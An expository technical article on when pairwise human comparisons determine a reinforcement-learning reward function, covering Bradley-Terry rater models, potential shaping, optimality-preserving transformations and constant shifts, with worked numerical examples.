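# When pairwise comparisons determine a reward function, and how the answer depends on the model of the rater

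## What would it mean for comparisons to determine a reward function?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that steers a robot or plays a game, for example) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function determines that reward by assigning a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. The function is easy to write down for chess but hard for a task like scrambling an egg, so researchers often infer it from a person's judgement. This person, called the rater, sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. After many such choices, a program looks for a reward function that would explain them, and usually more than one would. Further choices rule out some of these functions, but others fit every choice the rater could ever make, and which ones do so depends on what we assume about the rater.

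The method draws on two older fields, the statistics of paired comparison and inverse reinforcement learning. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the history of the first from the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who rated chess players in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it was named after them. In this model, each item i has a positive strength π_i, and i beats j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from optimal behaviour and worked out the set of all reward functions that would make it optimal, so the field faced the problem of multiple possible rewards from the beginning. Economists knew of this problem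 too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces today's preference learning back to Daniel McFadden's models of consumer choice in the 1970s, and concludes that the reward remains only partially identified.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) combined the two at scale. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots. They fitted a neural network to the choices with the Bradley–Terry rule, treating the total reward in a clip as its score, and trained the agent on the network's output. Raters had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers also noticed that the choices didn't determine the overall level of the reward, so they set the average reward to zero by convention.

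### States, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a and moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. The triple (s, a, s') is called a transition, and the reward function R assigns it a number, R(s, a, s'). Some processes have terminal states, where the episode ends and no further reward follows. A policy specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state.

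A segment is a finite run of consecutive transitions, such as one of the clips above; a trajectory is a complete run from an initial state. The return of either is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. Many authors call the discounted sum of rewards over a segment the partial return, since it leaves out whatever happens after the segment ends.

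Three further quantities describe how good a situation is for an agent that plays as well as possible. The optimal value V*(s) is the return that such an agent can expect from state s. Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a first and playing optimally afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = the average, over the possible next states s', of R(s, a, s') + γ V*(s')

V*(s) is the largest value of Q*(s, a) over the actions a available in s. The optimal advantage is A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It is 0 when a is optimal and negative otherwise, and its magnitude is the value lost by taking a instead of an optimal action.

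A single gamble is enough to illustrate these definitions. From the start state, the agent chooses "safe", which gives a reward of 0, or "risky", which gives a reward of w or l with probability 1/2 each. The episode then ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a gamble of this shape in a proof, with a loss of 10 and a prize of either 11 or 9. Here are three smaller versions.

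| Reward function | w | l | Average of risky | Best action | A* of safe | A* of risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −1 | +0.1 | risky | −0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 | safe | 0 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | risky | −0.1 | 0 |

A and B differ only in the size of the prize, but that difference reverses the best action. C has far lower stakes than A but has the same best action and the same two advantages. w and l belong to transitions that share the same action and differ only in the state reached by chance.

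### What the rater judges and how the rater errs

To get from choices back to rewards one needs a rater model, and a rater model has two parts. One part is the quantity that the rater judges. Christiano and colleagues assumed that it was the return of the clip, without discounting. Knox and colleagues proposed regret instead, the sum of the optimal advantages along the segment with the sign reversed:

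regret = −(A*(s₀, a₀) + A*(s₁, a₁) + …)

Walking along a corridor to a goal shows how return and regret differ. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal ends the episode, and there is no discounting. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a return of −2, so a rater who judges by return has no reason to prefer either. The clip of steps towards the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because each step away from the goal wastes that step and the one needed to undo it. In a deterministic environment without discounting, regret equals V* at the start of the clip minus the sum of the return and V* at its end. Unlike return, regret therefore accounts for where the clip leaves the agent.

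Chance widens the gap between return and regret. Under reward A, an agent that takes the risky action and loses has a return of −1 but a regret of 0, because it made the right decision and lost by chance. Judging by regret is demanding, since raters have to know what the best play would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic when the rater has little expertise.

The other part of a rater model is how errors enter the choice. An error-free rater always picks the segment that does better on the judged quantity, and tosses a coin when the two tie. A Boltzmann rater errs at a rate that depends on how close the contest is. Let d be the lead of the first segment: its return minus the other's, or, for regret, the other's regret minus its own. The rater picks the first segment with probability

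1/(1 + exp(−βd))

where β, the inverse temperature, sets how rarely errors occur. In the corridor, a Boltzmann rater who judges by regret with β = 1 picks the clip of steps towards the goal 98% of the time. With β = 0.25 the figure falls to 73%. This is the Bradley–Terry rule again, with exp(βG) as the strength of a segment when return is what counts. It has a simple signature, which Hamilton and colleagues credit to the statistician I. J. Good: odds multiply. A rater who prefers i to j at 3 to 1 and j to k at 2 to 1 must prefer i to k at 6 to 1.

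"Return-based" and "regret-based" are alternative accounts of what the rater judges by, while "Boltzmann" describes how the rater errs. These can be combined freely, so a rater can judge by regret and never err, or judge by return with Boltzmann errors. There are also other models of error. Thurstone's model uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one, and in practice the two usually give similar fits. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people occasionally make mistakes even on easy pairs. This keeps every choice probability between 5% and 95%. One may also leave the error process partly or wholly unspecified. Even a Boltzmann model requires a decision about β, because only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, and a rater with twice the β is indistinguishable from one whose rewards are twice as large.

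### Unlimited data and finite data

A learner can fail to find the right reward function because it has too few comparisons, or because no number of comparisons would be enough. Econometricians treat these as separate problems. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) describes identification as the question of whether one would know a parameter if one knew the whole population behind the data. Estimating the parameter from a finite sample comes logically after that.

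For comparisons, knowing the population means knowing the exact probability that the rater picks the first segment in each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call this table of probabilities the conditional preference distribution. They start from it because comparison data encode it whatever process produced the choices. The identification problem is to determine which reward functions are compatible with the table. The answer also depends on which pairs the table includes. Knox and colleagues assume that every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often, which no real dataset comes close to.

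The standard way to estimate a reward function is to pick the one that makes the observed choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. According to Pukdee and colleagues, how quickly the estimate improves depends on the margin (roughly, how clearly one option beats the other) and on how well the comparisons connect the options to one another. If one group of items has won every contest against the rest so far, the best-fitting gap in strength is infinite. With a Boltzmann rater, more comparisons fix this because an upset eventually occurs. But more comparisons can't distinguish two reward functions that imply the same probability for every pair. For instance, when two responses to a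 question each receive a single score, adding 5 to both changes no probability, so, as Liu and colleagues put it, only differences in reward are identifiable.

Lewbel adds that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. Relaxing the half of the model that concerns errors shows how much identification depends on the model. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the logarithm of the rater's odds is the sum of a default leaning towards one option and the difference in reward multiplied by the rater's attention to that difference. Suppose a rater prefers i to j at 3 to 1, which is 1.1 on the logarithmic scale. A reward function that puts i below j by a full point still fits, given an attention of 1 and a default of 2.1 in favour of i. Suitable defaults and attention can be found for every pair and every reward function, so if nothing restricts them, the choices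 rule out no reward function. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) contains a milder case, in which the size of the noise may vary between responses and comparisons alone cannot determine the rewards and the noise together.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the ambiguity that remains when the assumed model of behaviour is correct from the errors that follow when it is wrong. Unlimited data would not remove either problem. With a wrong model, the learner may even settle on a single incorrect reward function with no remaining uncertainty.

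### Ambiguity and tolerance

Not every leftover ambiguity matters. Someone who wants only a good policy can live with an undetermined reward function as long as all the candidates recommend the same policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this observation into a general framework. Let f be the function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in the limit of unlimited sampling. Put two reward functions R₁ and R₂ in the same cell if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The cells partition the space of all reward functions, and the cell around the true one is the ambiguity: everything in it fits the data as well as the truth does. Now let g be the function that takes a reward function and returns whatever one wants to compute from it, such as the set of optimal policies. It partitions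 the same space in the same manner, and here the cell around the true reward function is the tolerance, the set of reward functions that would serve equally well. The data are guaranteed to suffice for the use if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all R₁ and R₂. In words, no two reward functions that fit the same data differ in that use.

In the gamble, with safe fixed at 0, each pair (w, l) is a point on a plane. For someone who cares only about the best action, the boundary is the line w + l = 0. Risky is best on the side containing A and C, and safe is best on the side containing B. If the learner finds out only l, each cell of f is a line on which l is constant. A and B both lie on the line l = −1 but on opposite sides of the boundary, so the data fail the test. If the learner instead finds out only the average of w and l, the cells are lines parallel to the boundary. None of them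 crosses it, so the data pass, even though they can never separate A from C.

Anything computed from a data source is therefore at least as ambiguous as the source itself. For instance, the exact choice probabilities determine which segment of each pair the rater favours, so a list of favourites cannot distinguish reward functions that produce the same probabilities. Combining two sources also leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each distinguishes some reward functions that the other does not. For example, learning w from one source and l from another determines the gamble completely.

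The test gives a yes or a no and doesn't measure how much reward a mistake would lose. If the true reward function is A and the learner settles on B, the agent plays safe and forgoes an average reward of 0.1 per episode. If the true reward function is (100, −1), which also lies on the line l = −1, the same mistake loses an average of 49.5 per episode.

The two main groups of researchers use the word "identifiable" differently. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable whenever more than one fits the data. Knox and colleagues call a rater model identifiable if every best-fitting reward function has the same set of optimal policies as the true one. Their definition fixes how the reward function will be used, and is the test above with optimal policies as g. A rater model can therefore be identifiable in their sense even when infinitely many reward functions fit the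 data equally well. Knox and colleagues also treat the discount factor as unknown, whereas Skalse and colleagues take it as given.

### A catalogue of transformations

A cell usually contains infinitely many reward functions, so we describe it by the transformations that turn one member into another. Data determine the reward function up to a set of transformations when two reward functions produce the same data if and only if a transformation in the set turns one into the other. Five transformations are enough to describe most cases.

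| Transformation | Change to the reward function | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Add γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of states that is 0 at terminal states | With γ = 0.9 and Φ = 1 at a doorway and 0 elsewhere, entering the doorway pays 0.9 more and leaving it pays 1 less |
| Successor redistribution | Change rewards across the possible next states, keeping their expected value for each state and action | A becomes C: both average 0.1 on the risky action |
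| Positive scaling | Multiply every reward by the same positive constant | A becomes (2.4, −2), with safe still at 0 |
| Constant shift | Add the same number to the reward of every non-terminal transition | A cost of 1 per step becomes a gain of 1 after a shift of 2 |
| Masking | Let the reward vary freely on a chosen set of transitions | Any number at all for a transition from "safe" to the winning outcome, which cannot occur |

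*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping as a way to modify a reward function without changing the optimal policy. In the doorway example, the agent gains 0.9 on entering and loses 1 a step later, which is discounted to 0.9, so the two cancel. The same cancellation happens at every intermediate state of a segment, so shaping changes the return of an n-step segment by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which involves only the first and last states. Skalse and colleagues call the shaping k-initial if Φ has the same value k at all initial states. It then changes the return of every complete trajectory by −k.

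A constant shift is sometimes a case of potential shaping. In a process with γ below 1 and no terminal states, setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere adds exactly c to each reward; for c = 1 and γ = 0.9, that means a potential of −10. With terminal states this construction fails, because Φ has to be 0 there. The shift of 2 in the table then turns a task of reaching the goal quickly into one of never reaching it, as Knox and colleagues observe. The gamble doesn't show this because every episode lasts one step, so a shift of 5 is the same as shaping with Φ = −5 at the start state.

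Whether successor redistribution links two reward functions depends on the transition probabilities. A and C have the same average only because the coin is fair. If the chance of winning were 0.4, risky would average −0.12 under A and +0.06 under C, and the best action would differ between them. The transformation also requires that rewards can depend on the next state, so there is nothing to redistribute if R depends only on s and a.

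With masking, it matters whether the mask covers impossible transitions or unreachable ones. An impossible transition has probability zero. An unreachable transition may be possible from its own starting state, like a step inside a locked room, but no trajectory from an initial state includes it. A mask that covers only impossible transitions is also a successor redistribution, because those transitions have zero weight in any average.

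None of the five turns A into B, alone or in combination, unless the mask covers transitions that do occur. A and B share a weaker property. In both, winning ranks above safe, safe ranks above losing, and safe is exactly zero. Skalse and colleagues use the term "zero-preserving monotonic transformation" for a change that keeps the order of all the rewards and keeps zero at zero. Positive scaling is the special case that also keeps the rewards' proportions.

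## Which differences between reward functions leave the best policy unchanged?

A learner who needs a reward function only to find a good policy can leave much about it unknown. Suppose the learner knows the transition probabilities, the initial states and the discount factor, and that these will not change. (A reward function that must also work in a changed environment has to meet stricter requirements.) Which reward functions could then replace the true one?

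### Potential shaping

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. As in the doorway example, these additions cancel at every intermediate state of a trajectory, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If sₙ is terminal, Φ(sₙ) is 0. If the trajectory never ends and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards 0, since Φ is bounded when there are finitely many states. In both cases, the return of the whole trajectory changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

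Averaging over all the trajectories that a policy can produce from a state s gives

new value of the policy from s = old value − Φ(s)

The change lowers every policy's value from a given state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences in value between policies stay the same and the best policy remains best. The same argument applies after a fixed first action. Q*(s, a) drops by Φ(s) for every action a, so the optimal advantages don't change. Without discounting, the proof also requires every policy to eventually reach a terminal state, which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* assumes.

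If the potential Φ equals V*, then the optimal value under the new reward function is 0 in every state, and the average reward for taking action a in state s is A*(s, a). This means an agent could act optimally by looking only one step ahead. Ng, Harada and Russell therefore advised designers to use potentials that approximate V*, and doing so cut learning time substantially in their experiments. Two reward functions can thus have the same optimal policies but differ a lot in how easily an agent learns from them.

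A bonus that doesn't come from a potential can change the best policy. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* cites this case as a warning, and a smaller example shows how the problem arises. Take a row of states in which each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100, without discounting, and add a bonus of 3 for each step forward. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next also adds 3 for a step forward, but it subtracts 3 for a step back. The round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as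 without a bonus.

### Is shaping the only safe change?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse. If a bonus F(s, a, s') cannot be written as γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then there are transition probabilities and an original reward function for which adding F leads to suboptimal policies. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes the condition "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). Positive scaling does not contradict this result, because the amount it adds to a transition depends on the original reward, while F is fixed.

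The theorem assumes that the designer picks the bonus before an adversary picks the environment, so it applies to someone who wants a bonus that is safe in every environment. A learner who knows the environment has more freedom. In the gamble from the previous section, for example, going from reward A to reward C adds −0.9 to winning, +0.9 to losing and nothing to playing safe. This cannot be shaping, which would add the same amount, −Φ(start), to all three, but it leaves the best policy unchanged when the coin is fair.

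According to *Reward Shaping*, the 1999 converse is only partial because it relies on a special assumption about the transition dynamics. Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions.

### Every change that keeps the optimal policies

For a known environment, Skalse and colleagues worked out the complete answer. They call R₂ an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

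the average over s' of [R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Their theorem is that two reward functions have the same set of optimal policies if and only if one is an optimality-preserving transformation of the other.

The function Ψ in the definition is the optimal value function of R₂. In every state, at least one action is optimal under R₁, and for that action the two sides are equal. No action makes the left side larger than Ψ(s). So Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left side over all actions, which is the equation that defines V* under R₂, and when γ is below 1 that equation has only one solution. The left side is then Q* under R₂, so the condition means that R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions in every state. Conversely, if two reward functions have the same optimal actions, then V* under R₂ satisfies the condition for Ψ.

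One can also turn the definition into a recipe. Choose any Ψ that is 0 at terminal states. For each state and action, choose a gap δ(s, a) that is 0 for the actions that should be optimal and positive for the others. Then set the average reward of a in s to

Ψ(s) − γ × (average of Ψ(s')) − δ(s, a)

The resulting reward function has Ψ as its optimal value function and −δ as its optimal advantages, and every reward function arises in this way. Apart from successor redistribution, a reward function is therefore determined by its optimal value function and its gaps δ. If rewards may depend only on the state and the action, no redistribution is possible, and these two determine the reward function completely. Shaping replaces the value function and keeps the gaps unchanged, while positive scaling multiplies both by the same number. A general optimality-preserving transformation may replace the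 value function and resize each gap separately, as long as zero gaps stay zero and positive gaps stay positive.

In the gamble, Ψ is 0 once the episode has ended, so only Ψ(start) can be chosen. To get from A to C, Ψ(start) must equal the average reward from playing risky under C, which is 0.1, and must be greater than the 0 from playing safe. Ψ(start) = 0.1 meets both conditions. To get from A to B, Ψ(start) would have to equal −0.1, the average reward from playing risky under B, and also be greater than 0, which is impossible.

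The individual rewards have the same order under A and B, but the best action differs because the order of the rewards does not determine the order of their averages. Adding up rewards over time can cause the same kind of reversal, even without chance. If one route gives a reward of 3 and ends, and another gives a reward of 2 twice, the second route is better by 4 to 3 without discounting. Raising the 3 to 5 keeps the order of all the individual rewards but makes the first route better.

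#### Ties and unvisited states

Requiring the same set of optimal policies is slightly too strict for someone who needs only one of them. If the true gamble has w = 1 and l = −1, both actions are optimal, so a learner who settles on A loses nothing by always playing risky. But if A is the truth and the learner believes that the actions tie, the agent may play safe and earn less reward on average. In the extreme case, a reward function that is 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour but can't guide the choice of policy. Skalse and colleagues set this one-sided tolerance aside because it doesn't divide the reward functions into cells.

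The reward function can vary even more if only the agent's actual path matters. An optimal agent may never enter some states it could reach, such as a side street off the best route. The rewards there can change a great deal, as long as they don't make the detour worth taking.

### Rankings and deliberate randomness

Learning algorithms often don't find the best policy. An agent might instead learn the policy that ranks tenth under the learned reward function. If that function agrees with the true reward function only on the best policy, the tenth-ranked policy could be terrible under the true one. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggested that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, but they left open which transformations do so.

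Adding a third action to the gamble shows how much stricter this requirement is. Suppose "forfeit" always pays −0.5, while under A risky still averages 0.1 and safe 0. Lowering forfeit to −5 changes neither the best action nor the order of the three. But a policy that plays risky 95% of the time and forfeits 5% of the time drops from an average of 0.07, which is better than always playing safe, to −0.155, which is worse. Since policies may mix actions in any proportion, their ranking depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the actions' average rewards.

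*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution. The result assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of them reachable.

Their proof starts from the fact that a policy's expected return is a linear function of how often it is expected to visit each state–action pair, with later visits discounted. The weight on each pair is its average reward. The visit counts that policies can achieve fill out a solid region within a flat space, and two linear functions order all the points of such a region identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling the reward accounts for the multiple, and shaping it accounts for the constant.

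The last step of the proof counts dimensions to find which changes to the reward function leave every policy's expected return the same. With ten states, none of them terminal, and four actions in each, there are 40 average rewards. The visit counts span 31 dimensions, which leaves 9 independent ways to change the average rewards without affecting any policy's return. Potentials that average 0 over the initial states also provide 9 such ways, so there can be no others. Including the multiple and the constant, the ranking leaves 11 of the 40 dimensions undetermined. The optimal policy determines far less. If each state has a single best action, every one of the 40 averages can move a little in either direction without changing the optimal policy.

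Other applications require more than a ranking. Many algorithms keep the agent's behaviour somewhat random by maximising the expected return plus α times the entropy of the action choices. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. For a single decision, the resulting policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(average reward/α). Under A with α = 0.1, the agent plays risky 73% of the time. If all rewards double, the figure rises to 88%. Doubling α as well brings it back to 73%, because multiplying the rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing α by it.

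In longer tasks, the formula uses a version of Q* that includes the value of future entropy instead of the average reward. Shaping lowers this quantity by Φ(s) for every action in s, so the change cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Skalse and colleagues proved that for a given α, the entropy-regularised policy determines the reward function up to shaping and successor redistribution, with no freedom to rescale. In practice, someone who tunes α by trial and error can compensate for an unknown reward scale. The same is true of tuning the weight on the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during fine-tuning.

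| Use of the reward function | What has to be right | Harmless changes | Effect of doubling every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the optimal policies | Which gaps are zero | Any optimality-preserving transformation | None |
| Ranking all policies | The gaps, up to a common positive factor | Shaping, successor redistribution, positive scaling | None |
| Computing the entropy-regularised policy for a given α | The exact gaps | Shaping, successor redistribution | Less randomness; under A with α = 0.1, risky goes from 73% to 88% |

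A and C have the same gaps, so they are interchangeable in all three rows. A and B are interchangeable in none.

### When is a constant shift harmless?

Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot detect a constant shift, so it matters whether one can do damage. Adding c to every reward before the end of an episode raises the return of a trajectory of T steps by

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

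or by cT without discounting. If no trajectory ever ends and γ is below 1, every return rises by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). The shift is then potential shaping with the constant potential −c/(1 − γ), and it is harmless for all three uses in the table.

That potential is not available when there are terminal states, because Φ must be 0 there. The increase in return now depends on T, which the agent may be able to influence. In the corridor example, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Let γ be 0.9. After a shift of c, each step gives c − 1. Walking straight to a goal n steps away returns 10(c − 1)(1 − 0.9ⁿ), and never arriving returns 10(c − 1). If c is below 1, both returns are negative and the shortest route is still best. At c = 1, every reward is 0 and all policies tie. For any larger c, the agent does best by staying away from the goal forever. If the last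 step gives 8 instead of −1 before the shift, staying away is best only when c exceeds 2.

A negative shift can also do harm, by making the agent hurry to end the episode. Suppose that there is no discounting, that reaching a goal five steps away gives a reward of 10, that entering a pit one step away ends the episode with a reward of −5, and that all other steps give 0. The best policy is to go to the goal. After a shift of −4, the route to the goal returns 10 − 20 = −10 and the pit returns −5 − 4 = −9, so the best policy is to enter the pit.

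Skalse and Abate treat constant shifts as a special case of shaping without mentioning this exception. Their definition of shaping doesn't require Φ to be 0 at terminal states. With γ below 1, this amounts to letting the agent keep collecting c at every step after the episode ends. Under that convention, a shift of 2 leaves the best policy in the corridor unchanged, because an agent at the goal receives 2 per step forever, while one still walking receives only 1.

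A shift is also harmless in a task that ends, provided that the agent cannot affect when it ends. Suppose that every episode lasts exactly T steps and that the state includes the current step t. Then the potential

Φ = −c(1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γ)

is 0 at the end, as it has to be, and adds exactly c to every reward before that. Without discounting, the corresponding potential is −c(T − t), the shift multiplied by the number of steps left, with a minus sign.

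## What does a rater who judges by total reward reveal?

A Boltzmann rater errs more often when two options are close in value, so the frequency of errors indicates how far apart the options are. If the rater judges by return, a learner can calculate the difference between two returns from the probability that the rater chooses one over the other. How much of the reward function the learner can determine from these differences depends on which pieces of behaviour the rater compares.

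### A fixed list of items

In the simplest case there is no behaviour, only a list of items with one score each, such as chess players or answers to a question. Suppose that item i has the score u_i and that a Boltzmann rater picks i over j with probability p. Inverting the choice rule gives

u_i − u_j = (1/β) × ln(p/(1 − p))

Since odds multiply, differences in score add up. With β = 1, odds of 3 to 1 for i over j mean that i scores ln 3, or 1.10, higher than j, and odds of 2 to 1 for j over k mean that j scores 0.69 higher than k. So i scores 1.79 higher than k, even if nobody compares the two. The learner therefore needs only enough comparisons to connect every two items by a chain.

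*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) expresses this requirement with a graph that has a point for each item and a line between any two items that the rater compares. If the graph is connected, one extra condition, such as requiring the scores to add up to 0, determines all the scores. If the graph falls into separate parts, each part needs its own condition (*Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization*, 2025). For example, two chess clubs that never play each other can each rate their own members, but adding 200 points to everyone in one club would not change anyone's chance of winning the games they play. Matches between one player from each club remove this freedom, provided the two play often enough to reveal their exact odds.

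If β is unknown, the scores are also determined only up to a positive factor, but the ratios between the gaps are still determined. In the example above, the lead of i over j is 1.6 times the lead of j over k, whatever β is.

A connected graph is enough for someone who knows the exact probabilities, but not for someone who has to estimate them. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a unique, finite best-fitting set of scores exists only under a stricter condition. However one splits the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the same condition for a whole family of ways to fix the constant. The condition fails if a player is undefeated, because that player's best-fitting score is infinite. Statisticians often avoid this by penalising large scores, but then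 the penalty rather than the data determines how far ahead the undefeated player is. A penalty also makes the choice of β matter, because halving β doubles the scores needed to explain the same choices, and larger scores are penalised more.

Exact probabilities can also fail to fit the model. Four items form six pairs but have only three independent differences in score, so most tables of six probabilities fit no set of scores. Even a table that fits is weak evidence of how the choices arose. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits whenever someone draws the winning and losing responses to a question independently from two sources. A response three times as common among the winners as among the losers then gets a score of ln 3, even if no rater added up rewards.

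For a list of items, the undetermined constant is only a convention, such as whether chess ratings centre on 0 or on 1,500. But it can matter a great deal when the values are rewards, as the corridor showed.

### Segments of every length

Skalse and colleagues first consider the most informative data possible. The rater compares all pairs of segments that can occur in the environment, whatever their lengths and starting states, and the learner knows β, γ and the exact choice probabilities. They prove that these data determine the reward function, including its scale, up to a mask of impossible transitions.

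The proof needs only one kind of comparison. Take a segment that consists of a state s and no transitions, like a still image. Its return is 0, because there is nothing to add up. Compare it with the segment that consists of the single transition (s, a, s'), whose return is R(s, a, s'). If the rater prefers the transition with probability p, then

R(s, a, s') = (1/β) × ln(p/(1 − p))

If β = 1 and a rater prefers a step along the corridor to no step at all 27% of the time, the step has a reward of −1. The learner can find the reward of every possible transition this way. The rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined because those transitions appear in no segment.

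The empty segment fixes the zero point because its return is 0 under every reward function. Adding c to all rewards changes the single transition's return by c but leaves the empty segment's return at 0, so the choice probability changes. Comparing a two-step segment with a one-step segment also works if γ is above 0. Adding c then changes the first return by c + γc and the second by c, and the difference of γc changes the choice probability.

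This rater's choices reveal more about the reward function than we need to find the best policy. They reveal potential shaping, even though it never changes the best policy. In the doorway example, shaping adds 0.9 to the reward for entering. If entering was worth 0 before, the rater now prefers it to an empty segment 71% of the time instead of 50%. The choices also reveal successor redistribution, because the rater sees lucky and unlucky outcomes of the same action as separate segments.

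### Complete trajectories

A rater who sees only complete trajectories, each starting from an initial state, reveals less. Suppose a robot starts in a hall, enters a workshop and leaves through one of two exits, which ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9. One reward function gives 0 for entering the workshop, 10 for the left exit and 5 for the right exit. Another gives 9 for entering, 0 for the left exit and −5 for the right exit. The route through the left exit returns 9 under both functions, and the route through the right exit returns 4.5. No comparison of complete trajectories can show whether the robot earns its reward for entering the workshop or for leaving it, but a comparison that includes a clip of the robot entering would.

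The two functions differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 10 in the workshop and 0 in the hall. According to a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues, reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities for complete trajectories can differ only by potential shaping with the same potential k at all initial states, and in the rewards they give to unreachable transitions.

The proof first treats the trajectories as a list of items. Comparing each one with the same reference trajectory determines every return up to a common constant. The returns under any two reward functions R and R' that fit the data therefore differ by the same amount, k, on every trajectory.

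Now choose a reachable state s and a path of n steps that leads to it from an initial state. Whatever the agent does after reaching s, the whole trajectory's return differs by k between R and R', and the path's contribution to that difference is always the same. The remainder, which is γⁿ times the difference in return from s onwards, must then be the same for every continuation. So the return from s onwards under R exceeds the one under R' by an amount that depends only on s. Call this amount Φ(s). The return from s is the reward of the next transition plus γ times the return from s', and subtracting one version of this equation from the other gives

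R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. Φ equals k at an initial state, because the path there has no steps, and 0 at a terminal state, because all further returns are 0. The argument doesn't involve transitions that no trajectory reaches, so their rewards remain unconstrained.

The potential Φ has to be the same at all initial states only because the rater compares trajectories with different starting points. If every comparison is between two trajectories from the same initial state, no comparison links different initial states, so each has its own constant and Φ may take a different value at each. This additional freedom does not matter for choosing a policy, since any potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies from each state.

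Comparisons of complete trajectories also reveal the level of the reward when episodes can end at different times. Suppose each step in the corridor gives −1, without discounting, and the rater compares reaching the goal in two steps with reaching it in four. The returns are −2 and −4, and with β = 1 the rater prefers the quick route 88% of the time. If each step gave +1 instead, the returns would be 2 and 4, and the rater would prefer the quick route 12% of the time.

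### Clips of equal length

In practice, raters rarely see either kind of data. According to *SP3O* (2026), the usual assumption is that a rater judges two segments of the same length by their undiscounted return. Adding a constant to every reward then raises both returns by the same amount, with or without discounting, so the choice probabilities don't change. Knox and colleagues conclude that such comparisons can't identify the best policy in tasks where the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts.

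Suppose that the end of the corridor furthest from the goal is muddy. A dry step gives −1 and a muddy step gives −2, so the agent should walk straight to the goal. The rater compares two-step clips taken from the middle of episodes. A clip with two dry steps returns −2, one with a dry and a muddy step returns −3, and with β = 1 the rater prefers the dry clip 73% of the time. The same percentage results from each of these reward functions:

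| Shift | Dry step | Muddy step | Rater prefers the dry clip | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −2 | 73% | Walk straight to the goal |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 73% | Stay out of the mud; reaching the goal makes no difference |
| +2 | +1 | 0 | 73% | Walk on dry ground forever and never reach the goal |

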